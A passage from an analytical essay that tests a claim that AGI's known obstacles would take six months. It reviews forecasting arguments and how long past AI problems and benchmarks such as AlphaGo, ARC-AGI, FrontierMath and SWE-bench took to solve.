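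Suppose the known obstacles take six months, and there is a 30% chance of a hidden problem that people find only after clearing them and that takes another ten years to solve. AGI then has a 70% chance of arriving after six months and a 30% chance of arriving after ten and a half years. The median wait is six months and the mean is three and a half years. The chance of AGI within five years is 70%, and it would still be 70% if the known obstacles took six weeks or four years. Two people can therefore agree about every known obstacle and still have very different timelines if only one of them thinks a hidden problem is likely.

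### Why people may see too few obstacles

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. In the best-known experiment, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. The students estimated 33.9 days on average, and 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took 55.5 days on average, about a week longer than their worst-case estimate, and about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. The usual explanation is that people picture the steps of the job in front of them and pay little attention to how long similar jobs took before.

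This effect alone would not weaken the six-month claim much. The students overran by about 64%, and the same overrun would turn six months into about ten. But the students knew what a finished thesis looked like and roughly what remained, whereas someone building the first AGI may leave whole steps out of the estimate.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research from the 1960s, thought the field had done this repeatedly. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he described the mistake of treating any early success as the first step on a continuous path to machine intelligence, so that each later improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey is higher up, but it can't reach the moon by getting better at climbing.

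Conjecture's list of game-playing agents and image generators is open to this objection. But the Wright brothers' first flight really was a first step, and a sceptic in 1903 could have made the same joke about it. The fallacy Dreyfus described is therefore a reason to ask for evidence that early successes lead continuously to AGI, but it doesn't show that they fail to.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, included the first-step fallacy among four fallacies in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Another is the assumption that what is easy for people is easy for machines. People see, talk and walk along a crowded pavement without noticing how they do it, so they tend to leave such abilities off a list of problems to solve. She also criticised researchers for describing programs with words like "understand" and for giving tests names like "reading comprehension",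 because a high score then makes it look as if the program has the whole human ability. She doubted, too, that intelligence could be separated from having a body. Language models have since learnt to hold a conversation, so one of her examples no longer holds. Her point about names still applies, since a developer can count an obstacle as cleared when a model has only passed a test named after it.

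Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made nearly the opposite complaint in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He had asked a panel of prominent researchers, some of whom had just said that AGI was decades away, to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two tentatively offered answers. One was unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other was scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about which person or thing a pronoun refers to. The Winograd prediction held for the two years but failed soon after. Yudkowsky concluded that experts who can't say what will still be impossible in two years have little basis for confidence that AGI is decades off.

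It was a good question, but people put on the spot before an audience may know more than they can turn into a safe prediction. The panel's silence also counts against confident optimists, because someone who can't say which feats are two years away has poor grounds for saying that none is more than six months away.

### When money can buy speed

Even if people know all the obstacles, only some kinds of problem can be solved faster with more effort. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked when AGI would become a problem that a government could solve quickly by spending heavily. They called this stage the runway. By then, researchers have made the main theoretical discoveries and can state the remaining questions clearly enough for engineers to work on them.

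Levin and Maas used the atomic bomb as their example. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of American GDP, or about $80 billion a year when Levin and Maas wrote. If the United States had spent a hundred times that share on nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had divided the work into problems such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, which different teams could tackle at the same time. Levin and Maas say a problem that can be divided this way has a large "surface area", a term they took from the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. A problem with a small surface area needs a few people to have a series of ideas, each depending on the last, so hiring more people hardly helps.

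They set out three possibilities for AGI. They thought it most likely that a runway lay ahead but that more basic research had to come first. The field might also have been on the runway already without knowing it, for instance if a much larger version of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would be enough to reach AGI. The third possibility was that there was no runway. Progress would then continue without a clear plan until a single discovery suddenly turned existing machines into AGI, and large-scale spending would never have been much use.

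In effect, Conjecture claimed that the field had reached the runway by 2023. Its timeline was also shorter than Levin and Maas's. They expected a successful project on the runway to take about three and a half years, like the Manhattan Project, or at most eight, like Apollo.

Levin and Maas proposed six kinds of evidence that the runway has arrived. Researchers would have a list of sub-problems that add up to AGI. They could predict how much improvement a given amount of computing power, data or time would buy. Most of the cost would be for equipment, which money buys more reliably than discoveries. Each likely bottleneck would have several possible solutions that teams could try in parallel. Experiments would give answers quickly. And well-informed companies and governments would act as if they knew the runway had arrived, for example by suddenly raising far more money. If most of these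 signs are missing, the field either hasn't reached the runway yet or will never have one. Levin and Maas accepted that nobody could tell which in advance, because only the sudden appearance of AGI would prove that there was no runway.

A lack of money was one of the main reasons Levin and Maas thought in 2020 that the runway was still some way off. No AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year, and they thought no private company could afford a full-scale project. The largest technology companies now each spend more than $80 billion a year on data centres and other equipment, much of it for AI. But spending shows only what investors and managers believe, and such beliefs can be wrong. Levin and Maas gave the example of DARPA, which spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on a programme that aimed at something like AGI, when the field was nowhere near ready.

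The other signs are less clear. Developers can predict fairly well how a language model's error at guessing the next word falls as they add computing power, but no formula connects that error to AGI. Experiments are quick in programming but slow in jobs where results take years. An agreed list of sub-problems would be the best single sign that the remaining obstacles can be cleared quickly and on schedule, but the field doesn't have one.

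### Multiplying the probabilities of every step

Some forecasters list the steps that must happen and estimate how likely each one is. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy contest. Ari Allyn-Feuer directs AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders is a research engineer at OpenAI with a good record in forecasting competitions. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and they took this to require that people already be using it on a large scale. They then estimated ten probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded.

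| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not cause too much delay | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause too much delay | 90% |
| Wars do not cause too much delay | 70% |
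| Pandemics do not cause too much delay | 90% |
| Depressions do not cause too much delay | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The lowest figure, 16%, comes from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, and that current chips are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expect chips to improve by a factor of at most about 100. Even then, AGI would cost too much unless it needed only about a thousandth of the brain's computation. They assume it could need anywhere from a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation to ten thousand times as much, with some chance of values outside that range.

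Their estimate uses the same arithmetic as the six-month claim, though the two seem opposed. Ten steps at 90% each give a 35% chance that all succeed. The ten probabilities in the table are equivalent to about 58% each, and their product is nearly ninety times smaller, because differences in confidence about each step compound. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, and they invite readers to substitute their own.

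Several readers thought this was the central flaw. Their first complaint was that the steps are correlated. A world with excellent algorithms would probably also have cheaper AI, better robots and more investment in chips. If five steps each have a 50% chance and are independent, all five happen about 3% of the time, but if they always succeed or fail together, the chance is 50%. Multiplying the probabilities is still valid for correlated steps if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps happening. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that theirs are, and that they would otherwise have given the growth in chip production a probability well below 46%. The remaining dispute is over whether they raised the later probabilities enough. It is hard to estimate probabilities for an imagined world where AGI is nearly ready without falling back on assumptions from the present one.

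They may not always have managed it. The 70% for wars depends heavily on Taiwan, where one company makes most of the advanced chips. But the preceding steps include an enormous expansion of chip production, which would probably make Taiwan less important. When a critic pointed this out, one of the pair agreed that their estimate of the war risk might be too high.

Critics also found failures that were counted twice. Better algorithms reduce the computation that AGI needs, so a shortage of algorithms and a shortage of chips are partly the same problem. A war slows AGI by delaying the other steps, and the estimates for those steps may already include some of that delay. The table has five rows for events that could slow AGI and none for events that could speed it up. One reader kept all ten numbers and added a 5% chance each for an international race, an investment boom, and an expensive early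 AGI that makes key discoveries. If any one of them could put AGI back on schedule, the total rises from 0.4% to about 14%. The reader admitted that rescuing a project decades behind is harder than delaying one barely on time, but even a 1% chance for each would give about 3%.

Self-driving cars offer a rough check on the brain comparison. One critic estimated that they run on about 10¹⁴ calculations a second, a millionth of the lower figure for a whole brain, even though driving uses many of the brain's abilities. This suggests that the 16% is too low. The reply was that the cars still learn slowly and drive badly in unfamiliar places, so a machine that drove as flexibly as a person might need far more computation.

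Their strict definition also explains much of the gap. If the six-month claim were true of everything in algorithms and learning, the first two rows would become certain, but the total would rise only to 1.7%, because the robots, the price and the factories would still be uncertain. If all five technical rows became certain, the total would be about 38%. The 0.4% estimate is not a forecast for AGI that matches skilled people at cognitive work, which needs no robots and could cost far more than $25 an hour at first. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that an expensive superhuman AGI would not meet their definition. Their estimate is most useful as a reminder that invention and widespread use are separate, and its precise value deserves little trust.

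### Can anyone know that no major idea is missing?

Benson-Tilsen and Demski argued about the hidden-obstacle question for several weeks in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Demski began with a probability of about 50% that AI far beyond human ability would arrive before 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave the work of OpenAI and similar companies less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by then, and he wanted to know how anyone could be so confident.

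He answers claims like Conjecture's by arguing that a lack of visible obstacles is not a reason to expect success. Engineers trust a bridge because they understand how it carries the load, not because they can see nothing to stop it from standing. In his earlier essay he accepted that some things do work unless something blocks them. An engineer who has designed ten similar gadgets can expect the eleventh to work because she already knows a lot about them. Nobody has built an AGI, so nobody has comparable knowledge to draw on.

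He also considered the argument that somebody will find whatever is missing because so many people are trying to build AGI. He thought this was partly true, but that people misuse it. They go from "somebody will work it out" to "we already know enough", and then conclude that nobody needs to work anything out. Having many people try makes success more likely, but it doesn't show how much is left to discover.

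Demski argued from the laboratories' record of changing their methods when the old ones neared their limits. They had added training on human preferences by November 2022 and moved to reasoning models in September 2024, and he saw no reason to think they had run out of such changes. But even in this relatively optimistic account, major changes come about two years apart, which is four times the claimed six months.

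Mateusz, an onlooker, compared the debate to whack-a-mole. Benson-Tilsen could keep naming weaknesses in language models and Demski could keep suggesting fixes, but at some point Demski should expect weaknesses that nobody had named yet. Demski replied that AI developers can fail as often as they like and try again, so they don't need a complete theory of intelligence in advance. He added that they don't have to fix every weakness themselves, because AI can help with the rest if it becomes good enough at AI research.

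Unlimited attempts make eventual success more likely, but they don't limit how long it takes. Demski's point about AI research is stronger, because it leaves only the obstacles between current systems and useful automated researchers. Benson-Tilsen agreed that automation could speed up research, but doubted that it would more than double the speed of the research that leads to AGI. He thought most researchers never have the kind of ideas that are missing, and that spare time alone doesn't produce them. Demski thought AI research had lacked people to carry out ideas more than it had lacked ideas. He said a professor's plan might take generations of graduate students thirty years to build, and wondered what would happen if AI cut that to a few weeks.

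They also drew opposite lessons from the success of language models. Demski took the arrival of machines that people could talk to as evidence that a good part of general intelligence was already in place. Benson-Tilsen answered that conversation had turned out to need less general intelligence than everyone had assumed. He compared extrapolating from these models to seeing carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and predicting that horses would soon pull a skyscraper. More powerful vehicles did arrive, but they needed engines rather than more horses.

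Demski worried that this reasoning would let a sceptic redefine creativity as whatever AI could not yet do. He pointed to small language models that had reached roughly the level of GPT-2 after training on about as much text as a person reads, which suggested that the usual need for much more data was not a basic flaw. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 was much worse than current models, so the result did not show that anyone could train a good model on so little text.

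Near the end, Demski went through the next few years step by step. He decided that success before 2030 would require either one or two more changes in training to be enough, or bigger models alone to get there before the money ran out around 2028. He lowered his probability to about 30%. Benson-Tilsen still thought that was too high. He said one would want to see a proof of concept for the core elements before predicting success within a few years, and he did not think current models were one.

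Benson-Tilsen has the better argument about what is known, because nothing Demski cited shows that few or no ideas are missing. But this supports uncertainty more than a late date. Someone who has no idea how many steps remain should give some weight to the possibility that only one or two do, and could arrive at 30% that way.

In a separate discussion on LessWrong, a participant argued that sceptics have a similar problem, because more computing power or more training may make up for an ability that seems to be missing, as has happened before. He thought nobody could show that an obstacle is real until developers had run out of ways to scale up, which he expected in the 2030s, and had then spent a few years training models on everything obvious that might help.

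That is a reasonable standard for an obstacle that current methods can never overcome. If it is applied evenly, optimists also can't declare before the 2030s that no such obstacle exists. Conjecture's six-month figure is easier to test, because an obstacle doesn't have to be permanent to disprove it.

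## Problems that were solved, and how long each took

The most direct way to test the six-month claim is to measure how long AI researchers took to solve past problems. Conjecture did not define serious effort or success, so each measurement depends partly on the choice of start and end dates. The reader who called the claim absurd in 2023 estimated that AlphaGo took one and a half to two years, AlphaFold at least three, and OpenAI Five at least two and a half. He pointed out that all three teams were large, well funded and focused, so it is hard to blame the delays on half-hearted effort.

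### AlphaGo, AlphaFold and OpenAI Five

The board game Go has too many positions for a computer to search them all. DeepMind's AlphaGo therefore combined search with two neural networks, one to suggest promising moves and the other to estimate who was winning. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

The team's 2016 paper in *Nature* gives no starting date for the project. In December 2014, some of the team's members published a neural network that chose Go moves, so the project took at least ten months to beat a professional. People usually date its start to 2014, which allows up to 21 months and roughly agrees with the reader's estimate. Researchers had been working on Go for much longer. Langford pointed out in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI* that they had known for a decade that one kind of search,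 which judges a position by playing random games from it, worked unusually well in Go.

AlphaFold took longer. It predicts the shape a protein folds into from the protein's chain of amino acids. Google DeepMind (2026) describes protein folding as the scientific problem it took up after AlphaGo and solved in 2020. Every two years, teams in a contest called CASP predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The first AlphaFold won in December 2018, but it was not accurate enough to replace laboratory work. In November 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers treat about 90 as comparable with an experiment. That was 23 months after the first AlphaFold's win and 56 months after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Counted from that match, the reader's estimate of "at least three years" was if anything too short, which favoured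 Conjecture.

OpenAI began its project to play Dota 2, a video game for teams of five, in November 2016. Its program, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions in April 2019, 29 months later, which is slightly less than the reader's minimum. The match used a restricted version of the game, with 17 of the more than 100 playable characters. The reader doubted that the program had reached professional level, because human players had not had much time to adapt to it.

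The usual reply, which the reader accepted in part, is that researchers now have better tools and far more computing power. Hardware did matter in these cases. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* lists its critical role among the main lessons of the *Nature* paper. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, and it won 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

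OpenAI's paper on the Dota project also supports the reply. The final program trained for about ten months, with many changes along the way. The team then spent two months training a new one from scratch with the finished design, and it won 98% of its games against the old one. DeepMind did something similar with Go in 2017, when, within three days of training, a new design overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

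But the two months and the three days were spent repeating a success. Most of the earlier time had gone into finding out what to build. Faster chips shorten that search by speeding up experiments, but researchers still have to choose which experiments to run. All three problems also suited machine learning unusually well. A game has a clear winner, and biologists had already collected a large public database of protein shapes. An obstacle without such advantages might take longer even with modern equipment.

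### The Winograd schemas

Another way to time progress is to measure how long after a benchmark's publication AI systems get nearly everything on it right. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an alternative to Turing's imitation game. A typical item is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", followed by the question "What is too big?" The answer is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", the answer is the suitcase. Levesque expected a machine to need common sense to answer both versions correctly, because their grammar is the same.

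People get more than 90% of Winograd schema questions right. In the only formal contest, in July 2016, the best program got 58%, not far above guessing. By 2019, language models with extra training on similar puzzles were scoring above 90%, about eight years after Levesque proposed the test and three years after the contest. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which two of his collaborators helped write, treats the result partly as a lesson in how well any narrow test can stand in for intelligence.

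### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first ARC puzzles in November 2019 to test whether a machine could work out a rule it had never met. Each task consists of small grids of coloured cells. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), the grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, there are ten colours, and a task usually has two to six worked examples. In one simple task, each example pairs a grid of several shapes with the same grid after all but the largest shape is removed. The solver then gets a new grid and must produce the right answer cell by cell, without being told the rule.

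Chollet designed the puzzles to resist memorisation. The rule changes from task to task, so remembering old answers helps little, and the organisers keep the final test tasks secret. The rules depend only on things young children understand, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Guessing is also hopeless, because even a ten-by-ten grid has 10¹⁰⁰ possible colourings.

Progress on the ARC benchmark was slow for years. The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the tasks, and by July 2024 the record was only 43%. Chollet and others had launched the ARC Prize that June, with a top award for an efficient program that reached 85%. In December, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the cost limit and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation, but the second run cost too much to win the award. Passing 85% took 61 months from the benchmark's publication, but only six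 months and nine days from the prize's launch.

Cognizant's result suggests that the ARC puzzles were more vulnerable to specialised training than Chollet had hoped. Its researchers trained a small model only on ARC data, and it solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks. Training and generating the answers took a little over four hours on one chip. Since a model trained only on coloured grids can score well, a good score by itself is weak evidence of general reasoning. The same model scored only about 17% on the next version of the test.

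ARC Prize released that version, ARC-AGI-2, on 24 March 2025, according to its blog. Its tasks combine more rules at once, but people without training can still solve all of them. The best AI systems scored in single digits at first. The winner of that year's contest, which required programs to be cheap to run, reached 24%, according to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The report describes the year's main advance as the refinement loop, in which a system attempts a task, gets feedback and revises its attempt. The big laboratories did much better by spending more. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026, eleven months after the benchmark's release. In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, matching the previous record, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

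ARC-AGI-3 followed on 25 March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that every model scored below 1% at launch, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest at 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 had reached about 30% by late July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, a little over five months after the benchmark's launch, with two very different scores.

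### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model during a test, and it controls what the model can see, remember and do. A game can take hundreds of moves, and each move requires a new request to the model. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward the notes it chose to keep but lost the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI had designed for its own models. These features preserved the hidden reasoning between requests and condensed the record of the game when it got too long.

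The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness, according to the technology news site TNW. Its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also corrects a widely repeated comparison with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Many people, including TNW in its earlier coverage, had compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored in the adapter.

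OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra appeared. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders (who had also co-written the 0.4% estimate for transformative AGI) explained that the harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. In effect, Sol had to work out the game again at each move. When they switched on the two memory features, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much text.

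ARC Prize replied that official scores need a standard set-up without any one company's settings, so that comparisons between companies are fair. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the minimal harness. The two set-ups measure different things. The Standard score is better for comparing models, but the adapter may be closer to the conditions human players had, because a person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. OpenAI also uses the same features in its ordinary products and did not invent them for this test.

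The adapter score is the relevant one for the six-month claim, because Conjecture said that people would overcome the obstacles without saying they had to change the model itself. A developer who fixes a model's poor memory by adding software around it has overcome that obstacle.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but it had ten people try each game and kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level. Bigio and Sanders estimate from the public records that the average tester would have scored 48%. If that is roughly right, Astra probably beat the average person even with the Standard harness. However, the estimate comes from a company with an interest in the answer, and the secret games are harder than the public ones.

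Astra in the adapter used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games it could finish. It calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. Unlike most work, the games have fixed rules and clear endings.

### FrontierMath and its errors

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI, a research institute, launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, some of which could take an expert weeks. It published two and kept 48 private. On launch day the best model had solved three of the 48, or 6.25%, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro solved six that autumn. Early in 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, and in September Astra scored 97.6%, fourteen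 months after the launch.

That last jump was partly due to repairs to the test. On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a new version after a review found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones in Tier 4, so 19 of the original 50, or 38%, had errors. If none of those 19 gave credit for a correct answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original test. Some of the errors may have been harmless, but nobody could have come close to 100% by answering correctly. Astra's 97.6% on the repaired test corresponds to 40 of the 41 remaining private problems.

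The errors also undermine an earlier estimate of what models could do. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled every available run and found that the models had together solved 57% of the problems. Epoch guessed that they would stay below 70% even with unlimited attempts. The 57% solved and the 42% later found to have errors add up to nearly 100%. This may well be a coincidence, but errors in the test probably explain part of the models' apparent limit.

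Leaked answers would inflate the scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learnt the answers, they should do better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had never seen and 25% of the 28 it had. With so few problems the difference could be luck, but it shows no sign of cheating. The check did not cover Astra.

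### SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam

SWE-bench Verified is a coding test made of 500 real faults and feature requests from open-source software. The model has to change the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Every task comes from a change that a human developer made, so people have solved all of them. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 as a cleaned-up part of a benchmark from October 2023. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33% of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed 80% in November 2025, 15 months after the set was published and 25 months after the original benchmark.

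By then, scores may have had little room left to rise. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 made up 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. A much higher score might mean that the model remembered the original fixes. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

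In January 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of about 2,500 expert questions in many subjects. The organisers kept a question only if the leading models of the time got it wrong, which guaranteed low scores at the start. The best models got less than 10%. Ten months later, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. There is no ordinary human baseline, because nobody is an expert in all of the subjects. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it checked.

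### How many took six months or less

The table gives two durations for each case, one measured from an early starting date and one from the latest date that seems defensible. For most benchmarks, "solved" means a score of about 85%. The exceptions are the Winograd schemas, where people score above 90%, and SWE-bench Verified, where faulty tests make 80% a fairer standard.

| Problem | Solved when | Early start | Months | Late start | Months |
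|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Beat a professional, October 2015 | 2014, project | Up to 21 | December 2014, first paper | 10 |
| AlphaFold | Near laboratory accuracy, November 2020 | March 2016, after AlphaGo | 56 | December 2018, first contest | 23 |
| OpenAI Five | Beat world champions, April 2019 | November 2016, project | 29 | June 2018, final training | 10 |
| Winograd schemas | 90%, 2019 | 2011, proposal | About 96 | July 2016, contest | About 36 |
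| ARC-AGI-1 | 85%, December 2024 | November 2019, publication | 61 | June 2024, prize | 6.3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 85%, February 2026 | March 2025, launch | 11 | March 2025, launch | 11 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 85% with the adapter, September 2026 | July 2025, preview | 14 | March 2026, launch | 5 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 85%, September 2026 | November 2024, first FrontierMath | 22 | July 2025, launch | 14 |
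| SWE-bench Verified | 80%, November 2025 | October 2023, older benchmark | 25 | August 2024, launch | 15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 85%, not reached by November 2025 | January 2025, launch | More than 10 | January 2025, launch | More than 10 |

Measured from the early dates, none of the ten problems was solved in six months or less. Measured from the late dates, only ARC-AGI-3 was, and ARC-AGI-1 missed by about nine days. If only results on the Standard harness count, ARC-AGI-3 comes off the list too, leaving none. The typical time is about two years from the early dates and about one year from the late ones.

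The time an obstacle takes includes the wait for a method that works, and that wait may be the most important part for predicting AGI. A defender of the six-month claim could start counting even later, from September 2024, when OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. A successor passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 about three months after that, but this count leaves out the years people spent without the method.

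The start of "serious effort" is also harder to identify for a benchmark than for a project. Few people at the large laboratories seem to have worked on ARC in its first few years, so the 61 months overstate how long a determined team would have needed. For newer benchmarks, counting from the launch can understate the time needed, because OpenAI and its rivals had been training models to write code and do mathematics long before SWE-bench Verified or Tier 4 existed.

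### Whether the times are getting shorter

Problems are probably being solved faster now. By the late dates, the four solved before 2021 took between 10 and 36 months. The five solved since then took between 5 and 15, and Humanity's Last Exam took at least 10. But this evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the older problems were mostly single projects that had to invent their methods, while the newer ones were benchmarks that several companies worked on with methods they already had.

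The ARC series should allow a better comparison, because the same people made all three tests for a similar purpose. The times were 61, 11 and 5 months counted from publication, but 6, 11 and 5 months if the first test is counted from the start of its prize, which removes the trend. Attention to the tests also grew a great deal over this period. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that by 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were all publishing ARC scores for their new models. Some of the fall from 61 months to 5 therefore reflects people trying harder, which the six-month claim already assumes, rather than an increase in how fast they could solve the tests.

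Some of the speed on ARC-AGI-3 also came from abilities that the models already had. Claude Opus 4.6 led the table at launch with 0.50% overall. ARC Prize's technical report on the test describes a harness from researchers at Duke University that raised the model's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. On at least some games, then, the starting score was so low because the set-up hid what the model could do.

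### Problems that never reach the table

Nine of the ten cases are in the table because somebody solved them, which makes such problems look quicker to solve than they are. Suppose researchers start on ten problems at the same time, and five take six months each while the other five take ten years each. Anyone who checks after two years and times only the solved problems will get an average of six months. Such a table also leaves out problems that nobody can score automatically, and this one leaves out driverless cars that work everywhere.

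A new test from Epoch shows how much the choice of problems matters. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch and the mathematician Thomas Bloom asked AI systems to settle 68 questions from the list left by Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. Bloom picked them from 652 open questions for their interest and difficulty. Each system had $300 to spend per problem and had to write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), although it had solved almost all of Tier 4 at about the same time.

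This is not strong evidence that AI lacks an ability humans have, since human mathematicians have not solved these problems either. Still, someone who had looked only at Tier 4, which contains questions a mathematician had already answered, might have concluded that AI had mastered research mathematics.

The selection also leaves out some quick successes, because researchers write benchmarks for things that AI can't yet do. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam threw out every question that the models could answer. An ability that arrives before anybody has thought of testing it has no starting date. Language models learnt to hold a conversation, summarise a report and translate between dozens of languages through general training, and some of these abilities would have looked like serious obstacles a few years earlier. A complete list would include more quick successes and more failures,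 and nobody knows which of these missing groups is larger.

Many benchmarks appear when progress is already in sight because researchers tend to test problems on which a machine has a chance, as one of Conjecture's readers noted. The best model could solve three of the Tier 4 problems on the first day. A short time from launch to solution may therefore reflect when the organisers published the test more than how hard the problem was.

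Old material in the training data can make a problem look solved when it isn't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the flaws before, so it built a fresh version without the historical ones. Astra scored 39% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. The fresh tasks may be harder, so memory may not explain the whole difference. But anyone relying on the original score would have counted the problem as solved too early.

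## Problems that sceptics expected to last, and how they have fared

Obstacles that experts wrote down in advance are a fairer sample than problems already solved, because nobody knew then which ones would be solved. Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected a set of them in 2019 and early 2020, just before OpenAI released GPT-3.

### Forty limitations of deep learning

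Cremer interviewed 25 experts, 15 from machine learning or other areas of computer science and the rest from philosophy, psychology, neuroscience, mathematics and engineering. She asked what kept deep learning from producing a system that performs like an average adult on the cognitive abilities needed for paid work, and what they believed deep learning would never be able to do. They named 40 limitations. She kept their terms, so some limitations may be the same problem under different names. She also chose people for the variety of their arguments, so the list can't show how common each opinion was.

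All 25 experts thought deep learning was useful, but they disagreed about how many of its limitations were serious. Cremer traced much of this disagreement to five open questions: whether neural networks form abstract concepts, how well they generalise, whether they can build models of cause and effect, whether long-term planning will emerge if the training environment is complex enough, and whether a machine has to learn by acting on the real world. The optimists thought that reasoning and planning might appear once networks were big enough, and that researchers might already have made all the basic discoveries. The pessimists thought each new ability would demand disproportionately more data, and one of them compared the optimists' confidence to religious faith.

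Cremer and Whittlestone, in *Canaries in Technology Mines*, turned answers from the same interviews into 34 milestones, whose short definitions make them easier to check. AI has clearly reached several of them. Language models can construct and take apart grammatical sentences, follow the characters in a long story and answer open questions about a picture. Mathematical reasoning has gone from a weakness to one of AI's greatest strengths. But models still don't learn continuously from new data, and they need far more data than people do. A few milestones, such as experiencing the world from a first-person perspective, are impossible to score.

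A forum reader who revisited the list in 2023 thought most of the barriers had already been overcome. That was probably too generous, because the clearest successes were in language, and problems with memory and efficient learning remained.

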